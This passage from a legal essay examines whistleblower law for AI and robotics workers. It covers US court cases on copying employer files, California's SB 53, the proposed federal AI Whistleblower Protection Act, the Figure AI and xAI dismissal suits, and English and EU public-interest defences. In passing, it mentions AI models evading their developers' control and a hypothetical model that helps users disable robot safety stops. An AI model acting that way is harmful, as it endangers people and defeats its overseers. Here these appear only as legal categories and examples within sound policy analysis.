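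An engineer at a private company who copies a digital file has a stronger position than Saavedra, because official misconduct applies only to public servants and the company still has its original. But after *Saavedra*, workers in New Jersey cannot assume that a good purpose will prevent a prosecution.

The majority stressed that Saavedra could have obtained evidence lawfully. After suing, she could have demanded documents through discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence. Before suing, she could have asked a judge to order the board to preserve them. These options help little when a safety engineer wants to report a danger but has no lawsuit to bring. That engineer needs an official who is willing and legally able to demand the file.

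### Can the employer sue over the copying?

Mary Cafasso learned that she was going to lose her job at General Dynamics C4 Systems, a defence contractor, and copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages, before she left, the National Law Review (2011) reported. She had looked only at file names, without opening any documents. She then sued the company under the False Claims Act, and it countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2009), ruled for the company on the contract claim without a trial.

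The Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling in 2011. The judges saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers but declined to decide whether one existed. Anyone relying on such an exception would have to show that removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim, and Cafasso's "vast and indiscriminate appropriation" could not meet that standard. The judges reasoned that an exception broad enough to cover her would make any confidentiality agreement unenforceable if the employee later filed a suit like hers.

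Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, was more selective. He believed he had found repeated wrongdoing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California in *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017), he emailed some of the bank's files to his personal account, printed audit reports and customers' account details, and downloaded more files to a USB drive. He said that he had properly opened every document in the course of his work and that each related to a specific allegation.

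Erhart gave information to the SEC and documents to the bank's main federal regulator. He also emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers, for safekeeping, and opened some files on his girlfriend's computer. The day after he sued the bank for retaliation, *The New York Times* published an article about the case. The parent company's share price fell 30%, and within days the bank countersued.

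The bank asked the judge to reject Erhart's whistleblower defences before trial. The judge refused to reject the main ones and considered each of Erhart's acts separately.

- **Reports to the government.** The bank could not enforce the confidentiality agreement against these. The public interest in protecting whistleblowers clearly outweighed the bank's interest, and enforcement would also have broken the SEC's rule on such agreements.
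- **Taking the files.** A jury would have to decide whether this was reasonably necessary to support the allegations.
- **The email to his mother.** Erhart would have a defence if the jury found that he was protecting relevant evidence from what he reasonably saw as a risk of destruction.
- **The press.** None of the whistleblower statutes he cited protects leaks to the media, but the bank had not yet shown that he leaked anything confidential.
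- **The lawsuit he filed publicly.** He could include confidential information if he reasonably needed it to make his claim.

The *Erhart* ruling protects workers more than *Cafasso* does because the judge accepted an exception that the Ninth Circuit had only discussed. But the ruling only let Erhart take his defences to a jury, and trial courts disagree about this exception. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a Virginia judge refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of company documents just because the papers might help them report a violation. In *Ruhe v. Masimo* (2012), a California judge excused whistleblowers who had taken only documents relevant to an alleged fraud.

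*Erhart* may not help a worker whose employer is doing something dangerous but lawful. The judge based the exception on whistleblower statutes, nearly all of which cover reports of lawbreaking. One, for bank employees, also covers "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Without a similar statute covering AI engineers, a judge would have little basis for setting aside an engineer's NDA.

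### Applying the factors to an evaluator's evidence

Across these cases, judges considered whether the worker had lawful access to the documents, how relevant they were, how many the worker took, who received them and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The *Erhart* judge contrasted two earlier cases. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), the law did not protect an employee who, just after missing a promotion, searched his supervisor's desk, copied a list ranking employees for layoff and showed it to a colleague who was due to lose his job. In *Deltek v. Department of Labor* (2016), an employee sent company documents to a home email account that she shared with her husband. She had chosen only relevant ones and reasonably feared that colleagues would shred them, and the court ruled that taking them would not have justified firing her.

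Suppose an evaluator at an AI company finds that a new model will help users disable the safety stops on factory robots. Her managers leave the result out of the safety report they give to customers. She suspects consumer fraud and plans to tell a lawyer and then, in confidence, the state attorney general. She could prove the omission with the two-page summary she wrote for her managers, the full test log, or a copy of the model.

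| | Two-page summary | Full log | Copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | She wrote it | She can open it for her job, but may not have permission to export it | She can run the model, but has no permission to take its weights |
| Relevance | It states the missing result | It contains the result, mixed with other tests and working attack instructions | Most of what the model can do has no bearing on the result |
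| Quantity | Two pages | Possibly thousands of pages | The company's most valuable asset |
| Recipient | Her lawyer and the attorney general | The same people, if they can keep the attack instructions secure | The same people, who probably cannot store or run it safely |
| Less intrusive route | Describing the result from memory, which is weaker proof | Giving them the summary and saying where the log is | Giving them the summary or log, or asking for a supervised test at the company |

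The summary is the safest choice, though it is still company property and her NDA probably covers it. The log is harder to judge, but she would have a reasonable argument under *Erhart* if she exported only the relevant test and had good reason to think the company would delete it. Copying the whole evaluation folder without reading it would repeat Cafasso's mistake.

Copying the model fails every test. Under *Niswander* and *Quinlan*, her lack of permission and the availability of better evidence count heavily against her. Under *Cafasso* and *Erhart*, she could not show that she reasonably needed the whole model to prove one omitted result. If she had to get around access controls to reach the weights, section 1833(b)(5) would also preserve her liability for that. Keeping a copy on her laptop would also expose the model to anyone who stole the laptop.

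### Should the law excuse copying at all?

The case for allowing some copying is that officials receive many more warnings than they can investigate. The *Erhart* judge quoted an article by the legal scholar Richard Moberly and colleagues, who noted that the SEC's whistleblower programme received over 3,200 tips in the 2013 fiscal year. Documents help the agency decide which tips deserve attention. Companies can also destroy the originals. The judge cited the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which shredded two tons of paper just before the SEC's investigation into Enron. An AI company could delete a test log much faster, and without the log it could describe the evaluator as a junior employee who had misread a preliminary result.

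Employers reply that a right to copy would invite abuse. Curtiss-Wright argued that employees who expected to lose their jobs would rummage through files for something to protect them from dismissal. Copying can also harm people outside the dispute, such as the customers whose Social Security numbers Erhart emailed to his mother. Copying files about AI systems could also put the wider public at risk, since other people could learn from a log of successful attacks how to carry them out.

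The timing of the copying says little about whether a worker is honest. Cafasso copied files after learning that her job would end, and Erhart copied some files when he believed his job was in jeopardy. A dishonest employee might copy files at that point to use against the company, but an honest one would also have reason to copy them before losing access. The "reasonably necessary" test handles this fairly well because a judge can compare the files with the allegations without guessing at motives.

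The test's main weakness is that the worker must apply it herself, perhaps in a single afternoon and without a lawyer, and a jury may review her choice years later. Justice Albin, dissenting in *Saavedra*, called New Jersey's version "amorphous" and complained that sensible people cannot tell beforehand whether taking a document is legal. A cautious evaluator would therefore take only the two-page summary, the evidence her company could most easily dismiss.

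## Do the new AI whistleblower laws solve the trade-secret problem?

Legislators have responded to the gaps in older law mainly by protecting whistleblowers' jobs. California did this for some AI workers in 2025, and a bill in Congress would do it for many more. Neither the statute nor the bill expressly addresses lawsuits by employers over trade secrets disclosed in a worker's report.

### California's general rule

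Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of a statute or regulation to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation. According to the text published by FindLaw, the section also protects an employee whom the employer suspects of reporting, and one who refuses to take part in unlawful activity. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies.

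The section does not protect a worker who warns about a danger when no law has been broken. LawAI's example is a lawfully released model that, after a little coaxing, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon.

Under subdivision (g), the section does not apply to "actions by employers against employees who violate" the confidentiality of certain legal and medical communications "or trade secret information". *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, a guide from California's utilities regulator, interprets this exclusion broadly to mean that state law does not protect private-sector employees whose disclosures reveal a trade secret.

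The federal immunity would protect an engineer who confidentially reported a crime to a prosecutor. But if the regulator is right, her company could still fire her and argue that subdivision (g) removes her state-law protection against retaliation. She could reply that she has not "violated" a trade secret by making a disclosure that federal law excuses, and the subdivision's wording is loose enough to support either argument.

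### The safety engineer at Figure AI

Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure AI, a Silicon Valley maker of humanoid robots, illustrates the gap in protection for workers who report dangers that break no law. Gruendel became the company's principal robotic safety engineer in October 2024 and alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*.

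He says that in July 2025 he measured how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit, and calculated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and left a quarter-inch gash in the steel door. He says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and told the chief engineer to move staff away from the machines.

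Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, weeks after giving him a raise and a good review. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) reports that, by Gruendel's account, the company cited a "change in business direction". A Figure spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that Gruendel sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He claims whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination, and seeks lost wages and punitive damages, among other relief. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published ruling on his claims and no reported counterclaim by Figure.

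The warnings described in these accounts stayed inside the company, so they revealed no secrets to outsiders. But to use section 1102.5, Gruendel has to connect them to a violation of law. He says Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan and then cut it back, and that he told the company's leaders this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning* reports his claim that the company "gutted" the plan in the same month that the funding round closed. Letting employees stand near the robots without barriers or training may have broken workplace-safety rules. His warning about putting the robots in people's homes is harder to connect to a law, although that danger could affect far more people.

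The lawsuit may also expose him to a trade-secret claim. His complaint put the impact-test results on the public record, and the federal immunity for court filings covers only documents filed under seal. Figure could more easily claim the full test data as a trade secret than the fact that the robot hits too hard.

A more recent case tests how broadly section 1102.5 applies. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026. Kim says a supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass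 destruction.

Kim's argument is a clever way to present a warning about danger as a report of lawbreaking. If courts accept it, section 1102.5 would cover many more safety warnings than it first appears to. But the section protects information that discloses a violation, and a court could decide that predicting one is not enough.

### What SB 53 added

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI that was more ambitious than SB 53. He then convened a working group to propose a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The group's draft report had a section on the importance of protecting whistleblowers. The legislature drew on the final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, when it wrote SB 53. In the bill's findings, the legislature calls whistleblower protections "key instruments to increase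 transparency".

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, after Figure had dismissed Gruendel and xAI had dismissed Kim. LawAI's guide describes an earlier version of the bill that was more generous in some ways, so the rules below come from the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its special protection covers only those employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes an evaluator who tests whether a model can help make weapons, but probably not a programmer who sees the same results while making the model run faster. The earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and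 unpaid advisers, but the enacted version leaves them out.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve a model doing one of the following:

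- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many serious dangers. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a model that can plan and execute cyberattacks, with expected damage of tens of millions of dollars, far below the threshold. If a hacker directs the model, that might also count as human oversight. LawAI asked about a model that gives terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives, which are not on the list of weapons. A robot that could fracture the skull of one person at a time would not qualify either, even if its maker were a frontier developer. The definition also excludes risks from lawful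 activity of the federal government, which could matter to someone working on military AI.

A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53's safety rules without having to show that the violation could lead to a catastrophe. Those rules require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and forbid them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

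These duties help with trade secrets because the federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to withhold any model that passes a certain test of bioweapons knowledge, and then releases one that has passed. An evaluator who confidentially tells the state attorney general is reporting a suspected violation, so the federal immunity can cover the trade secrets in her report. If the framework promised only to "consider" such results, she might have no violation to report. Companies write their own frameworks, so they partly determine when their employees have immunity.

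The law protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the state's whistleblower hotline. The law does not list journalists, state legislators or the employee's own lawyer as recipients. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their incident reports there. An employee who reports a violation to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to government agencies generally.

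Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the protected report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can intervene before trial, for example to stop a dismissal, and must consider whether the employer's action would deter other employees from reporting.

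SB 53 also fixes a weakness that LawAI found in the earlier version, which restricted company rules and policies but did not mention contracts. A frontier developer may no longer sign or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. A separate clause forbids new contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5. That clause mentions only entering into contracts, not enforcing them, so it may not help someone who signed an NDA years ago. It may also carry over the trade-secret exclusion in subdivision (g).

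SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. State officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before passing an employee's report to another part of government, and the public cannot obtain the report under the state's public-records law. These provisions suggest that the legislature expected employees to send trade secrets to the state, but they don't settle whether an employee is liable for doing so.

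### New York and Illinois

Some states protect workers who warn about a danger even if it is lawful and less than catastrophic. Illinois protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as LawAI points out. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law similarly protects reports to a supervisor or public body if the worker's belief is reasonable. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

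A robotics engineer could use either statute to report a machine that might badly injure one person. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, helps whistleblowers mainly by placing safety duties on developers. Section 740 and the federal immunity could both cover a report that a developer had broken those duties. Section 740 and the Illinois statute protect workers only against retaliation, not against a trade-secret claim.

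### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AI WPA) would set a national minimum. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. Chris Coons, one of the Senate sponsors, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

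The bill was still pending in July 2026. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is much broader than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, with no minimum for the employer's revenue or computing power. Its definition of AI includes an "embodied robot", so it would help an engineer in Gruendel's position. It has an exception of uncertain scope for any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. If household robots become common, a manufacturer could argue that the exception applies to them.

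Workers could report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. They could also report an "AI violation", which has two meanings in the bill:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

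The worker needs only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. The bill does not define "substantial and specific danger", but the phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for three decades. Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative fears about the future. A general worry that AI will one day escape human control probably would not qualify, but a measurement showing that a robot can fracture a skull seems specific enough.

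The bill would protect reports to a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It is unclear whether a state agency counts, because the bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying a federal one. The bill does not list the worker's own lawyer as a recipient, but the federal trade-secret immunity does cover disclosures to a lawyer.

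A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. At the department, the worker would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The bill does not repeat these burdens of proof for cases that move to court, so employers might argue for a stricter test there. A successful worker would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

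### Support and criticism

Bullock and Arnold, of LawAI, judged the AI WPA favourably in June 2025, mainly because it covers dangers that break no law. They also argued that it would place very little burden on companies, which could comply by not retaliating. To show that insiders are valuable, they cited the SEC's whistleblower programme, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012. The comparison is imperfect, because the SEC pays for successful tips and the bill offers no reward. The SEC programme does show that regulators benefit from insiders even in an industry with extensive disclosure rules.

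The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, also wants Congress to pass the bill, but with changes. In July 2026 it published an analysis titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say are new to federal whistleblower law and could take courts years to interpret. A worker might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, while the company could claim that any response, however cosmetic, was appropriate.

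The worker's burden may be lighter than they suggest. The bill protects information about conduct that the worker *reasonably believes* is an AI violation, and that standard seems to apply to the company's response as well as to the danger. A worker could therefore be wrong about whether the response was adequate and still be protected.

But the phrase also causes a problem with the timing of reports. Suppose an engineer discovers a dangerous fault in the morning and tells her manager that afternoon. The company has not had a chance to respond, so it has not failed to respond appropriately. If it fires her the next day, it can argue that her report was not about an AI violation. She would have a stronger claim if she had waited for the company to neglect the fault, which gives engineers an incentive to delay reporting even when a fault could hurt someone. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and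 colleagues recommend, would solve this.

They also object that the bill does not cover violations of state law. An employee who reports a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the breach also involved a substantial and specific danger or violated federal law. Because states have passed AI laws faster than Congress has, this omission could become more serious.

Another gap concerns outside evaluators. Some independent organisations test a company's unreleased models under an unpaid partnership. Their researchers might notice that the company has reported only its favourable results, but they are not its employees or contractors. The proposed amendment would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

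Even a worker who wins might not recover everything they lost. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. The bill doubles back pay but does not specify whether that includes shares the worker has not yet earned. Workers on employer-sponsored visas could also lose the right to stay in the country. The analysis proposes changes on both points, as well as protection for some public disclosures and for refusing unlawful orders.

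### Can the company still sue?

The two California laws and the federal bill differ in how they treat dismissals, NDAs and trade-secret suits.

| | Covers lawful dangers | Protects against dismissal | Blocks an NDA | Bars a trade-secret suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | No | Yes, but perhaps not if the report reveals a trade secret | Restricts company rules and policies, but does not mention contracts | No |
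| SB 53 | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, for covered employees | Yes, for covered reports | Not expressly |
| AI WPA (bill) | Yes, if the employer fails to respond appropriately | Yes, for a "lawful act" | Probably | Not expressly |

An employee with SB 53 protection has a reasonable argument against a trade-secret suit. To prove misappropriation, an employer will usually rely on the NDA to show that the employee owed it a duty of confidence. SB 53 forbids the employer to enforce an NDA against a covered report, so the employee can argue that sending the information to the attorney general broke no duty. She can also argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation. SB 53 does not define retaliation, but it directs courts to interpret the act liberally, which would help her.

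The company would rely on section 5(c) of SB 53, under which the act does not "relieve any party from any duties or obligations imposed under other law", or limit existing rights and remedies. The right to sue over a trade secret is an existing remedy, and an employee can owe a duty of confidence without having signed anything. The company could also sue under the federal DTSA, and a California statute cannot abolish a claim that Congress created. The federal claim also depends on a duty of secrecy, so the employee could still argue that she did not break one. But section 5(c) makes it risky to assume that she would win.

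The AI WPA has a different problem, because it protects a worker from retaliation for "any lawful act" in providing information. Suppose an engineer gives a federal agency secret test data about a danger that breaks no law. The trade-secret immunity does not apply, because she is not reporting a violation. Her employer could argue that she misappropriated a trade secret, so her disclosure was not a lawful act and the bill does not stop the company from firing her. If a court agreed, trade-secret law would expose her to a lawsuit and also remove the bill's protection for her job.

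A judge would have good reasons to reject this argument. The bill expressly covers dangers that break no law and names the officials who may receive reports of them, and detailed evidence of these dangers will often include trade secrets. The word "lawful" may be meant to exclude a worker who hacks into a restricted system or steals a colleague's password, but the bill does not define the word. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a protected report is not misappropriation.

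The bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" but does not make the failure illegal. Reporting it would therefore probably not count as reporting a "violation of law" under the federal trade-secret immunity.

Bullock and Arnold think the bill clearly resolves the NDA problem, because no contract could waive or alter the rights it creates. They seem right about contract claims over protected reports. The bill helps less against a trade-secret claim, which an employer can bring under a statute as well as a contract. The worker might persuade a court that the lawsuit was harassment or discrimination, which the bill forbids, and recover her legal costs, but she would still have to pay for her defence first.

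Gitau and colleagues propose a broader rule, modelled on the SEC's, against any attempt to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" a protected report. Their examples are all agreements, such as NDAs, but the general wording might also cover a threat to sue over trade secrets. Even this amendment would not state that the worker is immune from liability.

For now, a worker is much safer if she can honestly connect a danger to a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who believes her company misled the public about a catastrophic risk can report it in confidence to the California attorney general. SB 53 then protects her job, and the federal immunity protects her from a trade-secret claim. If the company has been open about the risk and has broken no rule, SB 53 may still protect her job, but she would have to persuade a court that it also protects her from a trade-secret claim.

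## How do British and European laws excuse disclosure in the public interest?

English judges first excused breaches of confidence that exposed fraud. By 1984 they would let a newspaper publish leaked documents about a faulty product, even though nobody had accused its maker of serious misconduct. The European Union (EU) relies mainly on legislation, which excuses some public disclosures of trade secrets. Since August 2026 that legislation has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Both approaches go further than the American immunity, which protects only confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials and lawyers.

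### From fraud to a faulty breath test

In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm of wool brokers asked a court to stop its former sales clerk from revealing its dealings. The clerk alleged that the firm had cheated its customers. The judge held that this would be a good defence if true, because "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity." On that reasoning, a duty of secrecy could not cover a fraud, so the clerk needed no excuse for revealing one.

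The Court of Appeal widened the rule in *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967). A laundry company's sales manager had resigned, taken confidential documents and given them to a newspaper. He said the company had not registered price agreements that competition law required it to register. The court refused to throw out his defence before trial. Lord Denning thought the exception covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, including misconduct that was only planned. But he thought the information should go to someone with a proper interest in receiving it, usually the police or a regulator, though some misdeeds might justify going to the press.

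Both cases still required the employer to have done something wrong. *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985) removed that requirement. Lion made the Intoximeter, which police used to measure how much alcohol drivers had drunk. Two former employees took to the press four internal documents indicating faults that could have caused courts to convict a significant number of drivers wrongly. Lion obtained an injunction against the former employees and Express Newspapers, who appealed. Three judges heard the appeal over six days in March 1984, according to ICLR's *Lion Laboratories Ltd. v. Evans and Others* (1984).

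Nobody disputed that the documents were confidential or that the employees had taken them without permission. Lord Justice Stephenson therefore asked whether the public interest in keeping confidences was stronger than the public interest in learning about matters of real public concern. He urged caution because people are curious about many private matters they have no need to know, newspapers profit from publishing them, and an informer would sometimes serve the public better by going to the police or another responsible body. The informer's motive did not matter.

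Stephenson favoured disclosure because a faulty machine threatened the liberty of an unknown number of people. He did not require proof that any driver had been wrongly convicted. Lord Justice Griffiths held that the defence could apply even though Lion had done nothing wrong. He explained that judges had come to speak as if disgraceful behaviour were necessary because most companies that lost such cases had behaved disgracefully. He saw "no sensible reason" to limit the defence in that way, and the court lifted the injunction.

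The obvious officials to tell were at the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, but it was already defending the machines. Five days before the hearing began, it assured Parliament that drivers with readings only slightly over the limit could ask for a blood or urine test, which left "a wide safety margin" (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 March 1984 vol 56 cc148-9W*, 1984). Workers on military robots can face the same difficulty if the government is the customer.

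In June 1985 the Home Secretary published a forensic study of the machines and told Parliament that the Intoximeter and a rival device were "fundamentally acceptable", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 June 1985 vol 81 cc340-1W* (1985). Employers could fairly complain that Lion had lost control of its documents over faults that the government later tolerated. But the judges had to decide on what people knew in March 1984, and an engineer with a worrying test result must likewise decide on what is known at the time.

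*Lion* is a limited precedent because the court decided only whether to stop publication before trial, not whether the former employees owed Lion damages. In the *Spycatcher* case (1988), about a retired intelligence officer's memoirs, Lord Goff added that anyone publishing an allegation must make reasonable inquiries, and that the allegation must be credible and come from an apparently reliable source.

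A signed NDA can also weigh against disclosure. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from reporting harassment allegations by employees who had signed NDAs when they settled their complaints. The judges gave weight to those agreements, partly because the employees had taken independent legal advice. An NDA that an engineer signs on her first day without legal advice may count for less.

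The public-interest defence applies to trade secrets as well as other confidences. Under Britain's 2018 trade-secret regulations, disclosing a trade secret is unlawful if it amounts to a breach of confidence, so if the public interest excuses the breach, the trade-secret claim should fail too.

### The Public Interest Disclosure Act

An English worker with a good public-interest defence could still lose her job. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added a set of rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects workers in Great Britain from dismissal and other ill-treatment. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the following:

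- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list.

The British health and safety category covers danger to even one person, whether or not anyone has broken the law. SB 53 protects reports of lawful dangers only if they could be catastrophic. If Robert Gruendel had worked for a British robot maker, his warnings about a machine that could fracture a skull would have fitted the health and safety category, and he would not have needed to argue investor fraud.

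The category is harder to apply to a disaster that is possible but improbable. The Act covers danger that has happened, is happening or is "likely". The Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a predicted breach of a legal obligation. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% would fail that test if she had to show that people will probably die. She could argue that the question under the Act is whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, and that a 2% chance of death is already a danger. That seems the better reading, but she might have to persuade a tribunal to accept it.

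The conditions become stricter as the audience widens. A worker who holds the reasonable belief described above can tell her employer or a lawyer advising her. To tell a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other recipient on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's remit and that her information is substantially true. The Health and Safety Executive is an obvious choice for a report about a dangerous factory robot. The right recipient is less clear for a chatbot that helps people plan cyberattacks, because the list is organised around particular industries and subjects.

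To tell anyone else, such as a journalist, the worker must believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, and one of these must apply:

- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person
- she reasonably expects her employer to punish her for telling either of them
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence.

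To decide whether a disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing and how the employer responded to any earlier warning. If the problem is "exceptionally serious", the worker can disclose it to a wider audience without meeting any of the three alternatives, as long as doing so is reasonable.

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer, including an NDA, to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. It covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, so a company cannot buy a departing employee's silence on these matters. OpenAI's exit agreements would have conflicted with this rule in Britain. But the section helps only if the disclosure meets the Act's conditions. A worker who contacts a newspaper too early may still be bound by her NDA, and she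 may not know until a tribunal decides what was reasonable.

The Act does not mention lawsuits over trade secrets. A worker sued for a protected disclosure could argue that the lawsuit is itself ill-treatment that the Act forbids. She could also rely on the *Lion* defence, and a judge would probably hesitate to punish a disclosure that Parliament chose to protect. Both arguments look strong, but the Act does not guarantee that either would succeed.

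Workers on secret military projects have much less protection. A disclosure does not qualify for protection if making it is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalises many unauthorised disclosures about defence and intelligence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), which concerned a former intelligence officer, the House of Lords held that defendants charged under the sections at issue cannot argue in their defence that the disclosure was in the public interest.

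### The EU's exception for revealing misconduct

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, requires member states' laws to give companies civil remedies against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets. Under Article 5(b), those laws must also require courts to dismiss a company's claim if the defendant was revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted "for the purpose of protecting the general public interest".

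The exception does not list permitted recipients, so it can cover a disclosure to a newspaper. It also applies to acquiring a secret, which helps a worker who copied a file. But it applies only to the directive's civil remedies, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing someone and does not by itself prevent a prosecution.

Lawyers disagree about what "misconduct", "wrongdoing" and "illegal activity" cover. If the exception applied only to illegal activity, the other two terms would add nothing, which suggests that some lawful conduct counts. Employers can answer that an open-ended definition of misconduct would let any employee with strong opinions publish a company's secrets. They can also point to recital 20, part of the directive's introduction, which refers to "directly relevant" misconduct. A court might compromise by applying the exception to lawful conduct only if it is about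 as serious as a legal violation.

Even the generous reading may be narrower than the English defence. All three nouns describe bad behaviour, whereas *Lion* concerned a faulty machine. An engineer who finds an unexpected danger in a robot might have to argue that her company's *response* is misconduct, for example because it keeps selling the robot without telling customers. Her case is weaker if the company is still investigating. She could then turn to other exceptions in Article 5, for freedom of expression and for legitimate interests that EU or national law recognises.

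The second dispute is about the defendant's purpose. Article 5(b) seems to require a court to ask what she was trying to do, which gives an employer a reason to search her messages for signs of anger or ambition. In *Lion*, the court treated motive as irrelevant. Recital 20 softens the directive a little by letting courts excuse a person who had "every reason to believe in good faith" that her conduct met the criteria. That would help someone who honestly misread a test log, but it offers less to a worker who was right about the danger and also wanted revenge.

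The European Commission's original 2013 proposal might have been harder to satisfy. It would have required the worker to show that disclosing the secret was necessary to reveal the misconduct, as well as that she acted in the public interest. The final text has a purpose test but no necessity test, so a worker who discloses a little more than she needed to can still use the exception.

### Germany's version

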